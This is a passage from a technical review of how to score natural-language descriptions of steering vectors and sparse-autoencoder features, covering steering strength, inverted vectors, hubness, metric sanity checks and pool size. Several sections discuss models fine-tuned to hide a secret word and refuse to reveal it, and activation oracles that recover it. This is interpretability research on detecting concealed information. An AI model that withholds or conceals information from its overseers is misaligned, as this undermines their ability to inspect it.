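The average cosine between δᵢ(v) and δⱼ(v) over pairs of instructions measures how consistent the effect of v is. The average cosine between δᵢ(v) and δⱼ(w) measures how similar that effect is to the effect of another vector w. If the second average is as high as the first, even a perfect description of v's effect cannot reliably score higher for v than for w.

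For six vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, including ones for hacking, disinformation and grooming, the similarity between vectors was well below the similarity within each vector. But the selection of vectors favoured this result, because a group of judges had removed those whose descriptions overlapped with others' before the test.

A related measure uses concept names instead of shifts. For each of the 128 instructions, a judge compares the unsteered answer with steered answers at three strengths and names the most prominent new concept. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the embedded names, which is higher if the vector adds the same concept across instructions. The table gives this average for the full difference-of-means vector, the SAE's parts that passed the filter, and randomly chosen activation differences that passed it, with the number of vectors in parentheses.

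| Data, model and layer | Full vector | SAE parts | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) |
| Unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
| Unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) |
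| Unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) |
| Unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none |

The SAE's parts are more consistent than the full vector in seven of eight rows. Some of this advantage comes from the filter, since the random differences that passed it also beat the full vector in five of seven rows. The SAE's clearer advantage is that it produces more usable vectors, since 36 of its 128 candidates passed the filter, compared with 13 of 128 random ones.

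A vector can score high on consistency and still have the wrong name. The "unsafe" vector is the most consistent full vector, at 0.504, but it mainly represents cyberattacks. The measure can also understate agreement. For a part described as "clinical discussion of diseases and medical complications", the judge's most frequent answers were liver cirrhosis (10 times), diabetes (8) and cancer (7). All three fit the description, but their embeddings differ.

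### Matching a description to steered text

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, test a description by asking a judge to match it to steered texts. They amplify an SAE feature or a neuron while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", using three prompts at four strengths to produce 12 short texts. They do the same for two other randomly chosen features, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, picks the set of 12 that fits the description. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

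This output-based test needs no reference label. It favours different descriptions from the paper's input-based test, which is a version of generation scoring that uses neutral sentences for comparison. For example, one feature in the paper fires on text about business competition but pushes the model's output towards war, so it may relate to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The description "business competition" would pass the input-based test, while "war" would pass the output-based test.

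The averages follow the same pattern. For SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, the judge correctly matched 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating texts and 56.5% of those based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. If the judge guesses at random whenever it doesn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about 24% and 35% of the descriptions, respectively. On the input-based test for neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts scored higher, at 85.6%, than those based on promoted tokens, at 71.2%.

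Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read both kinds of description for 100 features, considering only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. A reader's description can therefore disagree with a label inferred from activating texts and still be right about the feature's effect.

The authors call their output-based test fairly noisy. With only two random alternatives, a vague description may also be enough to pass.

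### How steering strength changes identification

A vector's observed effect depends on how strongly researchers add it. To measure this, De Schamphelaere and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B from an empty prompt and gave the resulting texts directly to the judge from their ten-candidate test, without a reader in between. They expressed strength relative to the median length of activations at the layer where they added the vector. They counted a text as degenerate if it was too short, repeated itself in a loop or contained too few letters.

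| Strength | AxBench, one text | AxBench, eight texts | Personas, eight texts | Degenerate, AxBench | Degenerate, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.5% | 31.4% | 23.9% | 49% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55.4% | 75.1% | 64.7% | 7% | 28% |
| 1 | 71.0% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 88.9% | 79.1% | 0% | 41% |

Accuracy rises with every increase in strength for the AxBench vectors, but for the persona vectors it peaks at strength 1 and then drops by almost 8 points, while the share of degenerate texts doubles. AxBench concepts are often simple topics, which a judge can recognise from a few keywords in broken text. A persona behaviour, such as wanting to remove safety precautions, probably takes a coherent sentence to express.

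High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the steered text is usable. One steered text for "calls to action" contained "EXPLORE AIM everyday benefit wisdom!", and the judge still identified the concept. The 0% in the last row only means that the texts passed a few surface checks.

Degenerate text is also common at the lowest strength, where steering is unlikely to be the cause. With an empty prompt and weak steering, the model may have little to write about. Measuring the share of degenerate texts without steering would test this explanation.

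A score can change considerably depending on how researchers count degenerate texts. Suppose 40 of 100 steered texts are degenerate and a judge matches 45 of the other 60 to the right description. The score is 75% if the researcher drops the degenerate texts and 45% if the researcher counts them as failures. Ong and colleagues avoid the problem by finding the widest range of steering strengths without degenerate output, then measuring how grades change across five strengths within that range.

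#### Choosing the strength after seeing the scores

De Schamphelaere and colleagues say they used the accuracy curve to choose strength 1 for their main comparison. At that strength, steered text is about as informative on persona vectors as the two best readers, but at strength 0.5 it would have trailed them by about 20 points. The choice matters less for AxBench, where steered text scores below both readers at every strength tested.

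Picking the best strength separately for each vector would inflate the score more, just as keeping the best of several descriptions does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses five instructions per concept to choose the strength and the rest for evaluation. This removes most of the bias, but it still requires knowing the concept.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a better rule for vectors with no known concept. They set the strength for each feature so that steering changes the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

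Steering strengths from different papers are often not comparable. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) multiplies the raw difference of means by α without rescaling it first. At α = 32, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, but this α cannot be converted into a strength on the scale above without the vector's length.

### Concept presence and excluded vectors

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* measures how often a reader mentions a concept that researchers have injected into the activations of an unrelated document. For each of 58 concepts, the researchers built a vector from 64 pairs of passages and added it at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed 48 web documents. The autoencoder then described the resulting activations at layer 24, and a judge decided whether each description was noticeably about the concept. Synonyms count,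 but a single incidental use of a common word does not. The average over concepts C and documents X is the concept-presence rate:

presence = (1 / (|C| · |X|)) · Σ over c in C and x in X of m(d(c, x), c)

where d(c, x) is the description and m is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

The target is the concept the injected vector came from, but the model processes that vector through 12 more layers before the autoencoder reads the result. The autoencoder mentioned the concept more reliably when reading from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. A miss may therefore mean that the model has transformed the concept, not that the autoencoder overlooked it.

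The concept-presence rate also fell when a short phase of extra training made the autoencoder's claims about the document more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This is probably because the injected concept is not in the document, so an autoencoder trained to keep to the text is less likely to mention it.

The 58 concepts exclude xylophones because the xylophone vector failed to steer the model. This exclusion makes sense if a description is supposed to state the vector's effect, since there is then nothing to describe, except perhaps "no visible effect". But if the target is the concept the vector was made from, the vector may still contain it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that were present in a model's activations at layers where steering towards them did nothing. A reader that wrote "xylophone" could therefore be correct,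 and the exclusion would hide both its success and the failure of a reader that missed the concept.

Leaving out one concept changes an average over 58 by less than 2 percentage points, but larger exclusions matter more. Of the 67 vectors that Ong and colleagues built for each model, only 52, 52 and 47 reliably changed their target behaviour in the intended direction. Suppose a reader names the concept for 90% of 52 working vectors but only 30% of the other 15. It would score 90% if the other 15 were excluded and 77% if they were included. Excluding vectors that don't work will usually raise the score if vectors that steer well are also easier to read, which seems likely but needs testing. Reporting both scores and the exclusion rule lets others see how much the exclusions change the result.

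In the xylophone case, the researchers used the same judge question to screen the concepts and to score the descriptions. If the judge has trouble recognising a concept, that concept may fail the screen for a reason unrelated to its vector, and the final score then doesn't reflect the judge's weakness.

### Vectors that suppress the concept they detect

Some vectors have a strong effect in the wrong direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B separated texts with and without the concept almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve of 0.97). Yet adding it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

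Torop and colleagues found such inverted vectors for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. They selected three for each combination, so their total of 45 does not measure how common the problem is. They also reversed the sign of the vectors they predicted to be inverted in a method that steers many heads at once. This improved the method's results in 27 of 30 experiments, which is better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

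For the inverted wealth vector, "seeking wealth" correctly describes what the vector detects, but "indifference to wealth" is closer to the effect of adding it. A reader trained to write texts that activate a vector, such as the one from De Schamphelaere and colleagues, would probably give the first answer. An embedding score may be almost the same for these near-opposites, and a forced choice can distinguish them only if both are options.

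Researchers can check for inversion before generating any answers. Torop and colleagues add a vector at one head and measure whether the activations of later heads move towards or away from those heads' own vectors for the same concept. They used the average direction of this movement to classify 90 vectors as regular or inverted, and were correct for 81% of them. They studied only attention heads, but most readers take vectors from the output of a whole layer, where inversion may be more or less common.

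A vector can also work on average but backfire on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this as the share of prompts on which steering lowers the model's preference for the intended behaviour. A description of such a vector's effect based on only a few examples can be wrong. If steering backfires on 40% of prompts, it has a 17% chance of backfiring on at least six of ten randomly chosen prompts, and a description based on those ten would probably get the direction wrong. Testing the description on many new prompts, as in the alignment score, should expose the error.

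## Why the scores disagree

Take an invented example. The target is "plant viruses", and the distractors are "scientific research", "gardening" and "computer viruses". One reader writes the generic description "scientific studies of biological topics". Another writes the specific description "mottled leaves on infected tomato plants". Their cosines with the four concepts are:

| Description | Plant viruses | Scientific research | Gardening | Computer viruses | Rank of target |
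|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Specific | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 1 |

The generic description is more similar to the target, but the specific one gives the target a better rank. Comparing two descriptions by similarity means reading down the first column, while ranking means reading along a row. A simple model shows why the two can differ:

s(d, c) = a(d) + b(c) + u(d, c)

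Here a(d) is how close the description is to concepts in general, b(c) is how close the candidate is to descriptions in general, and u(d, c) is the fit between this description and this candidate. The researcher wants to measure u, but comparing two descriptions on one target cancels only b(c), and ranking the candidates for one description cancels only a(d).

The generic description has an average cosine of 0.55 with the four concepts, and the specific one has an average of 0.36. Subtracting each description's average from its cosine with the target leaves 0.08 for the generic description and 0.12 for the specific one. The ranks stay the same, but the specific description now scores higher on similarity too.

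Subtracting each candidate concept's average cosine changes the ranks. Suppose the four concepts have average cosines of 0.35, 0.60, 0.38 and 0.33 with many descriptions of other vectors. "Scientific research", at 0.60, is then close to almost any description.

| Description, after subtraction | Plant viruses | Scientific research | Gardening | Computer viruses | Rank of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
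| Generic | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Specific | 0.13 | −0.29 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 1 |

The target now ranks first for both descriptions. A cosine of 0.71 is only slightly high for "scientific research", whereas 0.62 is very high for "plant viruses". The generic description still has the higher similarity because the correction subtracts 0.35 from both.

The corrected scores depend on which descriptions are averaged. If only these two were, the specific description would score higher for "gardening" (0.02) than for the target (−0.07). If a reader wrote the same generic text for every vector, the averages over its own descriptions would equal the generic row of the first table, and every corrected score would be zero. This is the right result because the text carries no information about the vector.

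### Generic descriptions and hubs

A generic description tends to raise the cosine with the target but worsen the target's rank if the pool contains a broad concept that fits the description even better. Trained readers can produce such text by default. Pepper and colleagues gave their adapters a vector of zeros to see what the learned bias alone would generate. An adapter trained on SAE labels produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", and one trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

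Descriptions probably shift towards these defaults when the vector is inserted weakly. The first default partly fits many SAE labels, so its cosines would be moderate even when its ranks are poor. The second looks specific but is close to only a few topics, so both scores would usually be low. A reader's failures can therefore score quite differently depending on the labels it was trained on.

Candidates have an equivalent problem called hubness. A hub is a candidate that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many descriptions, as "scientific research" is in the example. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists earlier work that found hubs in many kinds of data, including word and text embeddings. A few "rogue dimensions" may contribute to hubness. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) describes these as embedding dimensions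 with such high variance that they dominate the cosine.

A hub is a candidate that scores high against many descriptions. A hub among the distractors worsens the target's rank without affecting its cosine. If the target is a hub, both scores improve, even for poor descriptions. Researchers can find hubs by counting how often each candidate ranks first. In a test with 4,964 descriptions and 49,637 candidates, each candidate ranks first 0.1 times on average, so one that ranks first 50 times should be checked.

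A common correction is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS). *MINER* (2026), a paper on finding images from text, uses this form, rewritten here for descriptions and candidates:

CSLS(d, c) = 2s(d, c) − m(d) − m(c)

where m(d) is the average similarity of d to its k nearest candidates, and m(c) is the average similarity of c to its k nearest descriptions. Only m(c) can change the ranking for a given description, because m(d) is the same for every candidate. *MINER* uses k = 10. Performance hardly changed between k = 5 and k = 20, but k = 1 lowered recall@1 by about one point.

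Another correction, the inverted softmax, divides exp(β · s(d, c)) by the sum of the same quantity over the other descriptions, where β controls how much the closest ones count. *A Strong and Robust Baseline for Text-Image Matching* (2019) justifies both corrections by assuming that one query should not be the nearest neighbour of several items. This is reasonable when each concept has one vector in the test. But if a third of the vectors are about finance, "finance" should be close to many descriptions, and the correction would wrongly penalise it.

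*MINER* computes its averages from the whole test set, so adding or removing test items can change the ranks of the others. According to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), the usual alternative when test queries are unavailable is to estimate the correction from a separate bank, such as the training queries. When scoring readers, the bank could contain descriptions of vectors outside the test, so the correction would be fixed before anyone scores a test description.

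### Near-synonyms

A closely related distractor affects the rank much more than the cosine. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.692 between two embedded descriptions of a rose, 0.596 between descriptions of a rose and a flower, and 0.330 between descriptions of a rose and a jacket. A reader that describes a flower when the target is "rose" therefore loses only about 0.10 in cosine, but the target falls behind "flower" if both are in the pool. Exact match falls to zero, while a judge's grade for semantic closeness may stay high.

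A correct description can by chance score higher against a near-synonym than against the target concept. If individual cosines varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), "flower" would score higher than "rose" for about a quarter of the descriptions of a rose, and "jacket" would for about one in 200.

### Form mistaken for content

Matching the style of the reference labels can raise a description's similarity score even when its content is wrong. Pepper and colleagues separated style from content by training an adapter on SAE labels written entirely in capitals. They varied the scale at which they inserted each vector, and measured how often the output was in capitals and how often texts written from that output activated the feature.

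| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At the lowest scale, the descriptions have perfect form but their least accurate content. For the feature that fires on event listeners and callback functions, the adapter's description at scale 0.5 was that the assistant "is explaining how to use a new concept or feature". At scale 1.3, it was "event handling and callbacks in programming". The second description is correct, but it has a ROUGE-L of 0 with the feature's poor original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", while the first scores 0.32 (ignoring capitalization) because it shares "the assistant" and "a" with the label.

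Ranking removes much of the effect of shared wording if every label in the pool has the same form, because the wording then brings all the labels closer to the description. If only some labels begin with "The assistant", a description that begins the same way moves those labels up the ranking, whatever they are about.

### Long texts that mention many concepts

A long description raises the word-match score and lowers the cosine and ROUGE-L scores. In the secret-word test by Torrielli and colleagues, a reader that listed all 20 candidate words would always name the secret, but the list would have a low cosine with any one word. Their rule that the secret must come before the other 19 words guards against such lists.

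The effect on rank depends on whether the pool includes the other topics the description mentions. If a description covers the target and three other topics equally, the target can still rank first when none of the three is in the pool, but when all three are, each is as likely as the target to rank first.

Exact match can miss a target concept when the vector represents several concepts but the reader gives only one answer. Bersia and Gaintseva, in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". When that model gave a hint, an activation oracle assigned an average probability of 0.32 to "moon" and 0.06 to "leaf". A single answer will usually miss "leaf", although the probabilities may still show a trace of it.

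### Four scores for the same secret words

Bersia and Gaintseva also compare scores directly. Besides exact and semantic match, they record the probability that the oracle gives to the secret word at the point where its guess begins, and the word's rank among the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, counting from 0 for first place.

Exact recovery is 94% for an oracle trained on the original model, 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret, and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Across the same three oracles, semantic recovery falls from 99% to 86% to 51%. The average probability of the secret word falls from about 0.67 for the first oracle to 0.23 for the last. Semantic recovery falls least in relative terms because it gives credit for close guesses.

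The exact-match figures agree with the paper's detailed results for prompts that ask the model for a hint, the easiest of the five kinds of prompt. The averages over all five kinds are 64%, 35% and 14%. The choice of prompts therefore changes the first oracle's result by 30 points, far more than the choice between exact and semantic match does.

#### When exact match and rank seem to conflict

Some results look contradictory. For one model that refuses to reveal its hidden word, "book", the judge found the exact word in only 36% of the oracle's answers to hint prompts. Yet the word's median rank was 0, so it was the most likely token at least half the time.

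The scores disagree mostly because they come from different samples. The judge graded 25 answers, while the ranks come from 301. In a larger sample, where an answer counts as exact recovery if it contains the target's letters in sequence, exact recovery is 55%, which is consistent with the median rank. The two measures are also consistent for the original model's oracle, whose exact recovery in the larger sample is above 50% in every condition with a median rank of 0.

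Other differences come from how the scores are defined. In one condition for "wave", 60% of the answers contained the word's letters, but the median rank was 1, or second place. An answer of "waves" could have this effect, because it contains the letters of "wave" but may begin with a different token. If an answer doesn't follow the usual format, Bersia and Gaintseva look through its first 50 tokens and measure probability and rank where the target is most likely. This method requires knowing the target, and it makes a refusal look better on probability and rank than on either kind of match.

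A good rank in a large vocabulary can also be weak evidence. When the models answered unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?", the same oracle never named the secret. Yet across four versions of the word-guessing model, the median rank was between 342 and 511 for "book" and between 1,643 and 2,513 for "leaf", all in the top 2% of the vocabulary. These ranks probably reflect how readily the oracle guesses each word, so a rank of 400 is weaker evidence for "book" than for "leaf".

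#### Confidence and recognition

One oracle can be more confident than another but less accurate, so a score based only on confidence can favor the worse oracle. On hints about "leaf", the original model's oracle gave a probability of 0.80 to its top guess and 0.63 to "leaf". The oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" gave 0.86 to its top guess and only 0.28 to "leaf".

A reader's activations may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers on the oracle's activations to identify which of five words was the secret. For the "leaf" oracle and hint prompts, the classifier was right 93% of the time across the five words, but the oracle named "leaf" in only 14% of its answers about the model that hides it. The classifier may partly be detecting which fine-tuned model produced the activations, so 93% probably overstates how clearly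 the activations represent the words themselves.

Torrielli and colleagues found a similar gap without training a classifier. When none of an oracle's 20 free-text answers named the secret, forced choice among 20 words still identified it about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. An exact-match score of zero therefore does not show that the vector lacks the concept.

### Detection against generation

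Pepper and colleagues scored adapters on Llama-3.1-8B by detection and by generation. Detection uses a description to recognise texts on which a feature fires, and generation uses it to write new ones. The first two score columns in the table are for SAE features, and the last is for Wikipedia topic vectors.

| Source of the description | Hit rate in generation | Detection F1 | Recall@1 on topics |
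|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on these SAEs, scalar plus low-rank | 44.6% | 0.722 | 0.8% |
| Adapter trained on these SAEs, scalar | 46.1% | 0.706 | 8.7% |
| Adapter trained on another SAE, scalar | 47.6% | 0.677 | 8.4% |
| Adapter trained on topics, scalar | 39.3% | 0.519 | 79.4% |
| Adapter trained on topics, full matrix | 22.1% | 0.362 | 93.7% |
| Untrained *SelfIE* | 30.1% | 0.577 | 1.3% |
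| Original SAE labels | 36.6% | 0.722 | not applicable |

The scalar adapter trained on another SAE has the highest hit rate, while the scalar plus low-rank adapter ties with the original labels for the best F1. On Llama-3.3-70B the order reverses, with the scalar adapter scoring higher on detection (0.760 against 0.747) and the scalar plus low-rank adapter scoring higher on generation (69.7% against 66.8%). But those differences are less than two standard errors, so the reversal may be noise.

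The ranking reverses more clearly between the scalar adapter trained on topics and untrained *SelfIE*. The adapter leads by 9 points on hit rate but trails by 0.06 on F1, and both gaps are many times larger than the standard errors. The full-matrix adapter's recall of 93.7% and F1 of 0.362 are weaker evidence that the scores disagree, because they come from different kinds of vector. That adapter was trained to name topics, without any SAE features.

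The two SAE scores also evaluate different texts, because each score selects its own best label from the adapter's six. A row's hit rate and F1 therefore often belong to different labels, as these two features from the 70B model show:

| Label | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0% |
| "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 100% |
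| "The person's name is being requested or provided" | 1.00 | 0% |
| "The assistant is asking for the user's name" | 0.31 | 100% |

(SIMD instructions make a processor apply one operation to several numbers at once.) Pepper and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a feature has a core of concepts that reliably activate it and a periphery of related concepts that do so less reliably. A broad label covers both, so it misses few of the texts on which the feature fires, while a narrow label leads the writing model to write about the core concepts. These examples are among the most extreme of 1,000 features per adapter, so they show how far the scores can diverge but not how often.

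If the feature responded to syntactic formatting in general, as the first label suggests, some of the texts written from that label should have made it fire. The label may have scored well on the detection test because few of the non-firing texts contained code. In that case, a label about programming would separate firing from non-firing texts well even if it were much too broad.

The injection scale partly determines which kind of label an adapter writes. In 17 cases among the 20 features with the largest disagreement for each adapter, the best label for generation came from a higher scale than the best label for detection. At low scales the bias dominates and produces broad categories, while at high scales the vector has more influence. Tuning the scale to improve one score can therefore make the other worse.

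The breadth of a fixed reference label has a similar effect when that label is the target. A description about SIMD instructions scores much higher than a vague description of programming under generation scoring, but it would probably have a lower cosine similarity with the first label.

### Testing the score itself

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, propose two checks that any score for an explanation should pass. They apply to scores that compare where a neuron fires with where a concept is present. Suppose a neuron fires on pictures of pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

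| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the inputs that contain the concept "pet". Recall is the share of firing inputs that contain the described concept, so "pet" and "animal" both score 1. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the neuron fires, so "pet" and "dog" both score 1. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that contain the concept and make the neuron fire by the number that do at least one of these, so only "pet" scores 1 among the three.

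The checks generalise this example. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the correct concept's positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. Both changes should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if its score falls in more than 90% of cases, both on real networks and on simulated ideal neurons. The table shows how often the scores fell on real networks for some of the 18 metrics.

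| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |

IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also pass. The cosine similarity here is between a list of activations and a list of concept labels, so this result doesn't show whether cosine similarity between text embeddings would pass.

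Most failures come from rare concepts. For an ideal neuron that fires on a share γ of the inputs, doubling the positive labels lowers the area under the ROC curve by only γ / (2(1 − γ)). The drop is 0.005 at γ = 0.01, but many SAE features fire as rarely as γ = 0.001, where the drop is 0.0005, too small to count.

A metric that passes the checks can still give misleading scores if the test texts are a biased sample, as the two rows for correlation show. This can also happen with F1. If a feature fires on one text in 1,000 and its label is twice as broad as it should be, a test with 100 firing and 100 random non-firing texts will contain, on average, about 0.1 texts that expose the error, so the expected F1 is close to 1. Using non-firing texts on closely related subjects would make the test more sensitive.

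*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in an earlier audit of 300 GPT-4 explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 had a score of at least 0.8, which is the correlation between real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation, measured on five top-activating and five random texts. In tests on new examples of each explained concept, the average F1 was only 0.56. F1 and the original score had a correlation of −0.1, although a weak correlation is expected when every original score is between 0.8 and 1.

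Generation scoring fails the missing labels test because it measures a form of precision, so a description that covers half of the concept can still get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining such a score with a separate measure of recall.

#### Checks for target matching

Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that comparing a description with a "correct" text is reliable at all, because many neurons have several meanings or respond to patterns that are hard to put into words. The objection is weaker for a vector built from a chosen concept, but a similarity score still needs testing. A researcher can adapt their checks by starting with a correct description d, such as a paraphrase of the label, and altering it to make d′. The share of targets for which

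s(d′, c) < s(d, c) − ε

shows how reliably the score detects the alteration. For the target "rose", useful alterations include:

- a broader concept ("a flower")
- a narrower one ("a white climbing rose")
- the correct description followed by three unrelated concepts
- a different concept in the same sentence pattern

A second correct paraphrase should serve as a control, because its score should not fall. The usual difference in score between two paraphrases is also a better ε than 0.001, since almost any rewording changes a cosine by more than that.

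Word match cannot detect the unrelated concepts, because the target word is still in the description. ROUGE-L will often fail on the repeated sentence pattern, as it did when it scored "the bark of a tree" above "green foliage of a tree" for the target "leaf". Recall@1 will not detect the broader concept unless the pool contains "flower" or another candidate that fits the description better than "rose" does. A judge might pass every check, but its rubric determines whether "a flower" should lose marks.

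### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what a researcher wants to know, and each has a weakness to check for:

| Question | Suitable score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reader name the concept without help? | Whole-word match or a judge's grade, on one free-text description | Long lists of guesses |
| Can the reader recognise the concept at all? | Forced choice or target probability | Words the reader favours regardless of the vector |
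| Does the description distinguish the concept from related ones? | Rank | Hubs and duplicate concepts |
| How close is a description that misses the exact concept? | A judge's grade, or cosine minus the description's average | Credit for matching form |
| Can someone use the description to recognise when a feature fires? | Detection F1 | Non-firing texts that are too easy |
| Can someone use it to write texts that make the feature fire? | Generation scoring | Descriptions that are too narrow |

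Reporting the cosine and rank for each vector, as well as the averages, makes it easier to see why the two scores disagree. A high cosine with a poor rank suggests a generic description, a hub or a near-synonym. If the same distractor ranks first for many unrelated targets, it is probably a hub or the reader is producing similar descriptions for different vectors, and reading a few descriptions will show which. If the top-ranked distractor changes with the target and is always close to it in meaning, the pool contains near-synonyms. A low cosine with a rank of 1 more often means that the description is much longer than the label or written in a different style.

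## How the candidate pool changes the result

Identification accuracy depends on how many concepts are in the candidate pool and which ones they are. The effect of pool size is easier to calculate.

### Pool size

Take one description and its target, and draw a distractor at random from a large catalogue of concepts. Let p be the probability that the target scores higher than this distractor. A pool of N candidates contains N − 1 distractors, so if the draws are independent, the target comes first with probability

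P(rank 1) = p^(N−1)

Even a small chance of losing to each distractor adds up quickly:

| p | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91.4% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.995 | 95.6% | 60.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.1% | 90.6% | 36.8% |

Because p usually differs between vectors, the expected recall@1 for a set of vectors is the average of p^(N−1), which can be very different from the average p raised to the power N − 1. Pool size can therefore change which of two readers scores higher. For example, if reader A has p = 0.99 on every vector, and reader B has p = 1 on 80% of the vectors and p = 0.5 on the rest, A scores higher with 2 candidates (0.99 against 0.90), but B scores higher with 100 (about 0.80 against 0.37).

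| Pool size | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 80.0% |
| 24 | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 80.0% |

Someone would choose A after testing with ten candidates but B after testing with 100. B's true accuracy at N = 100 is 80%, but raising its average p of 0.9 to the 99th power would give 0.003%.

Reader A behaves much like a reader that always names the right broad category and nothing more. Suppose a share q of the catalogue are animals, and every animal vector gets the description "an animal". The target then ties with every other animal and beats everything else. If the researcher breaks ties at random, the target comes first with probability

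(1 − (1 − q)^N) / (Nq)

For q = 0.02 this is 91% at N = 10, 43% at N = 100 and 5% at N = 1,000. So a reader that never tells a dog from a horse can identify nine animals in ten when the pool is small and random. (The 43% is above A's 37% because a single random order decides all the ties, so the wins are not independent.)

Reader B resembles one that either names the concept exactly or misses it completely. A p of 0.5 means the target ranks in the middle of the catalogue. If B's failures were pure guesses instead, p would vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the target's chance of ranking first would be 1/N. B would then score 82% at N = 10, still below A.

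Real readers seem closer to B. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the judge eight sets of texts for each of their 119 persona vectors, and the judge identified 83.7% of the MAEM's sets. It identified all eight sets for 93 vectors, compared with the roughly 29 expected if every set had the same chance of success. For the other 26 vectors, it identified about a quarter of the sets.

The Wikipedia topics show the same pattern in a large pool. Pepper and colleagues' trained adapter ranked 82.9% of topics first among 49,637 candidates. If p were the same for every topic, only about one topic in 1,000 would rank below third, but 1.6% ranked below 100th.

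### From a large pool to a smaller one

Researchers who evaluate recommender systems ran into this problem when their catalogues became too large to rank in full. Many began to rank the right item against a small random sample of other items. Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* shows that the results can put recommenders in the wrong order. Its example has three recommenders, five test cases and a catalogue of 10,000 items. The sampled columns use 99 random distractors and average over 1,000 repetitions.

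| Recommender | Ranks in the full catalogue | MRR, full | MRR, sampled | Recall@10, full | Recall@10, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 20% | 57% |

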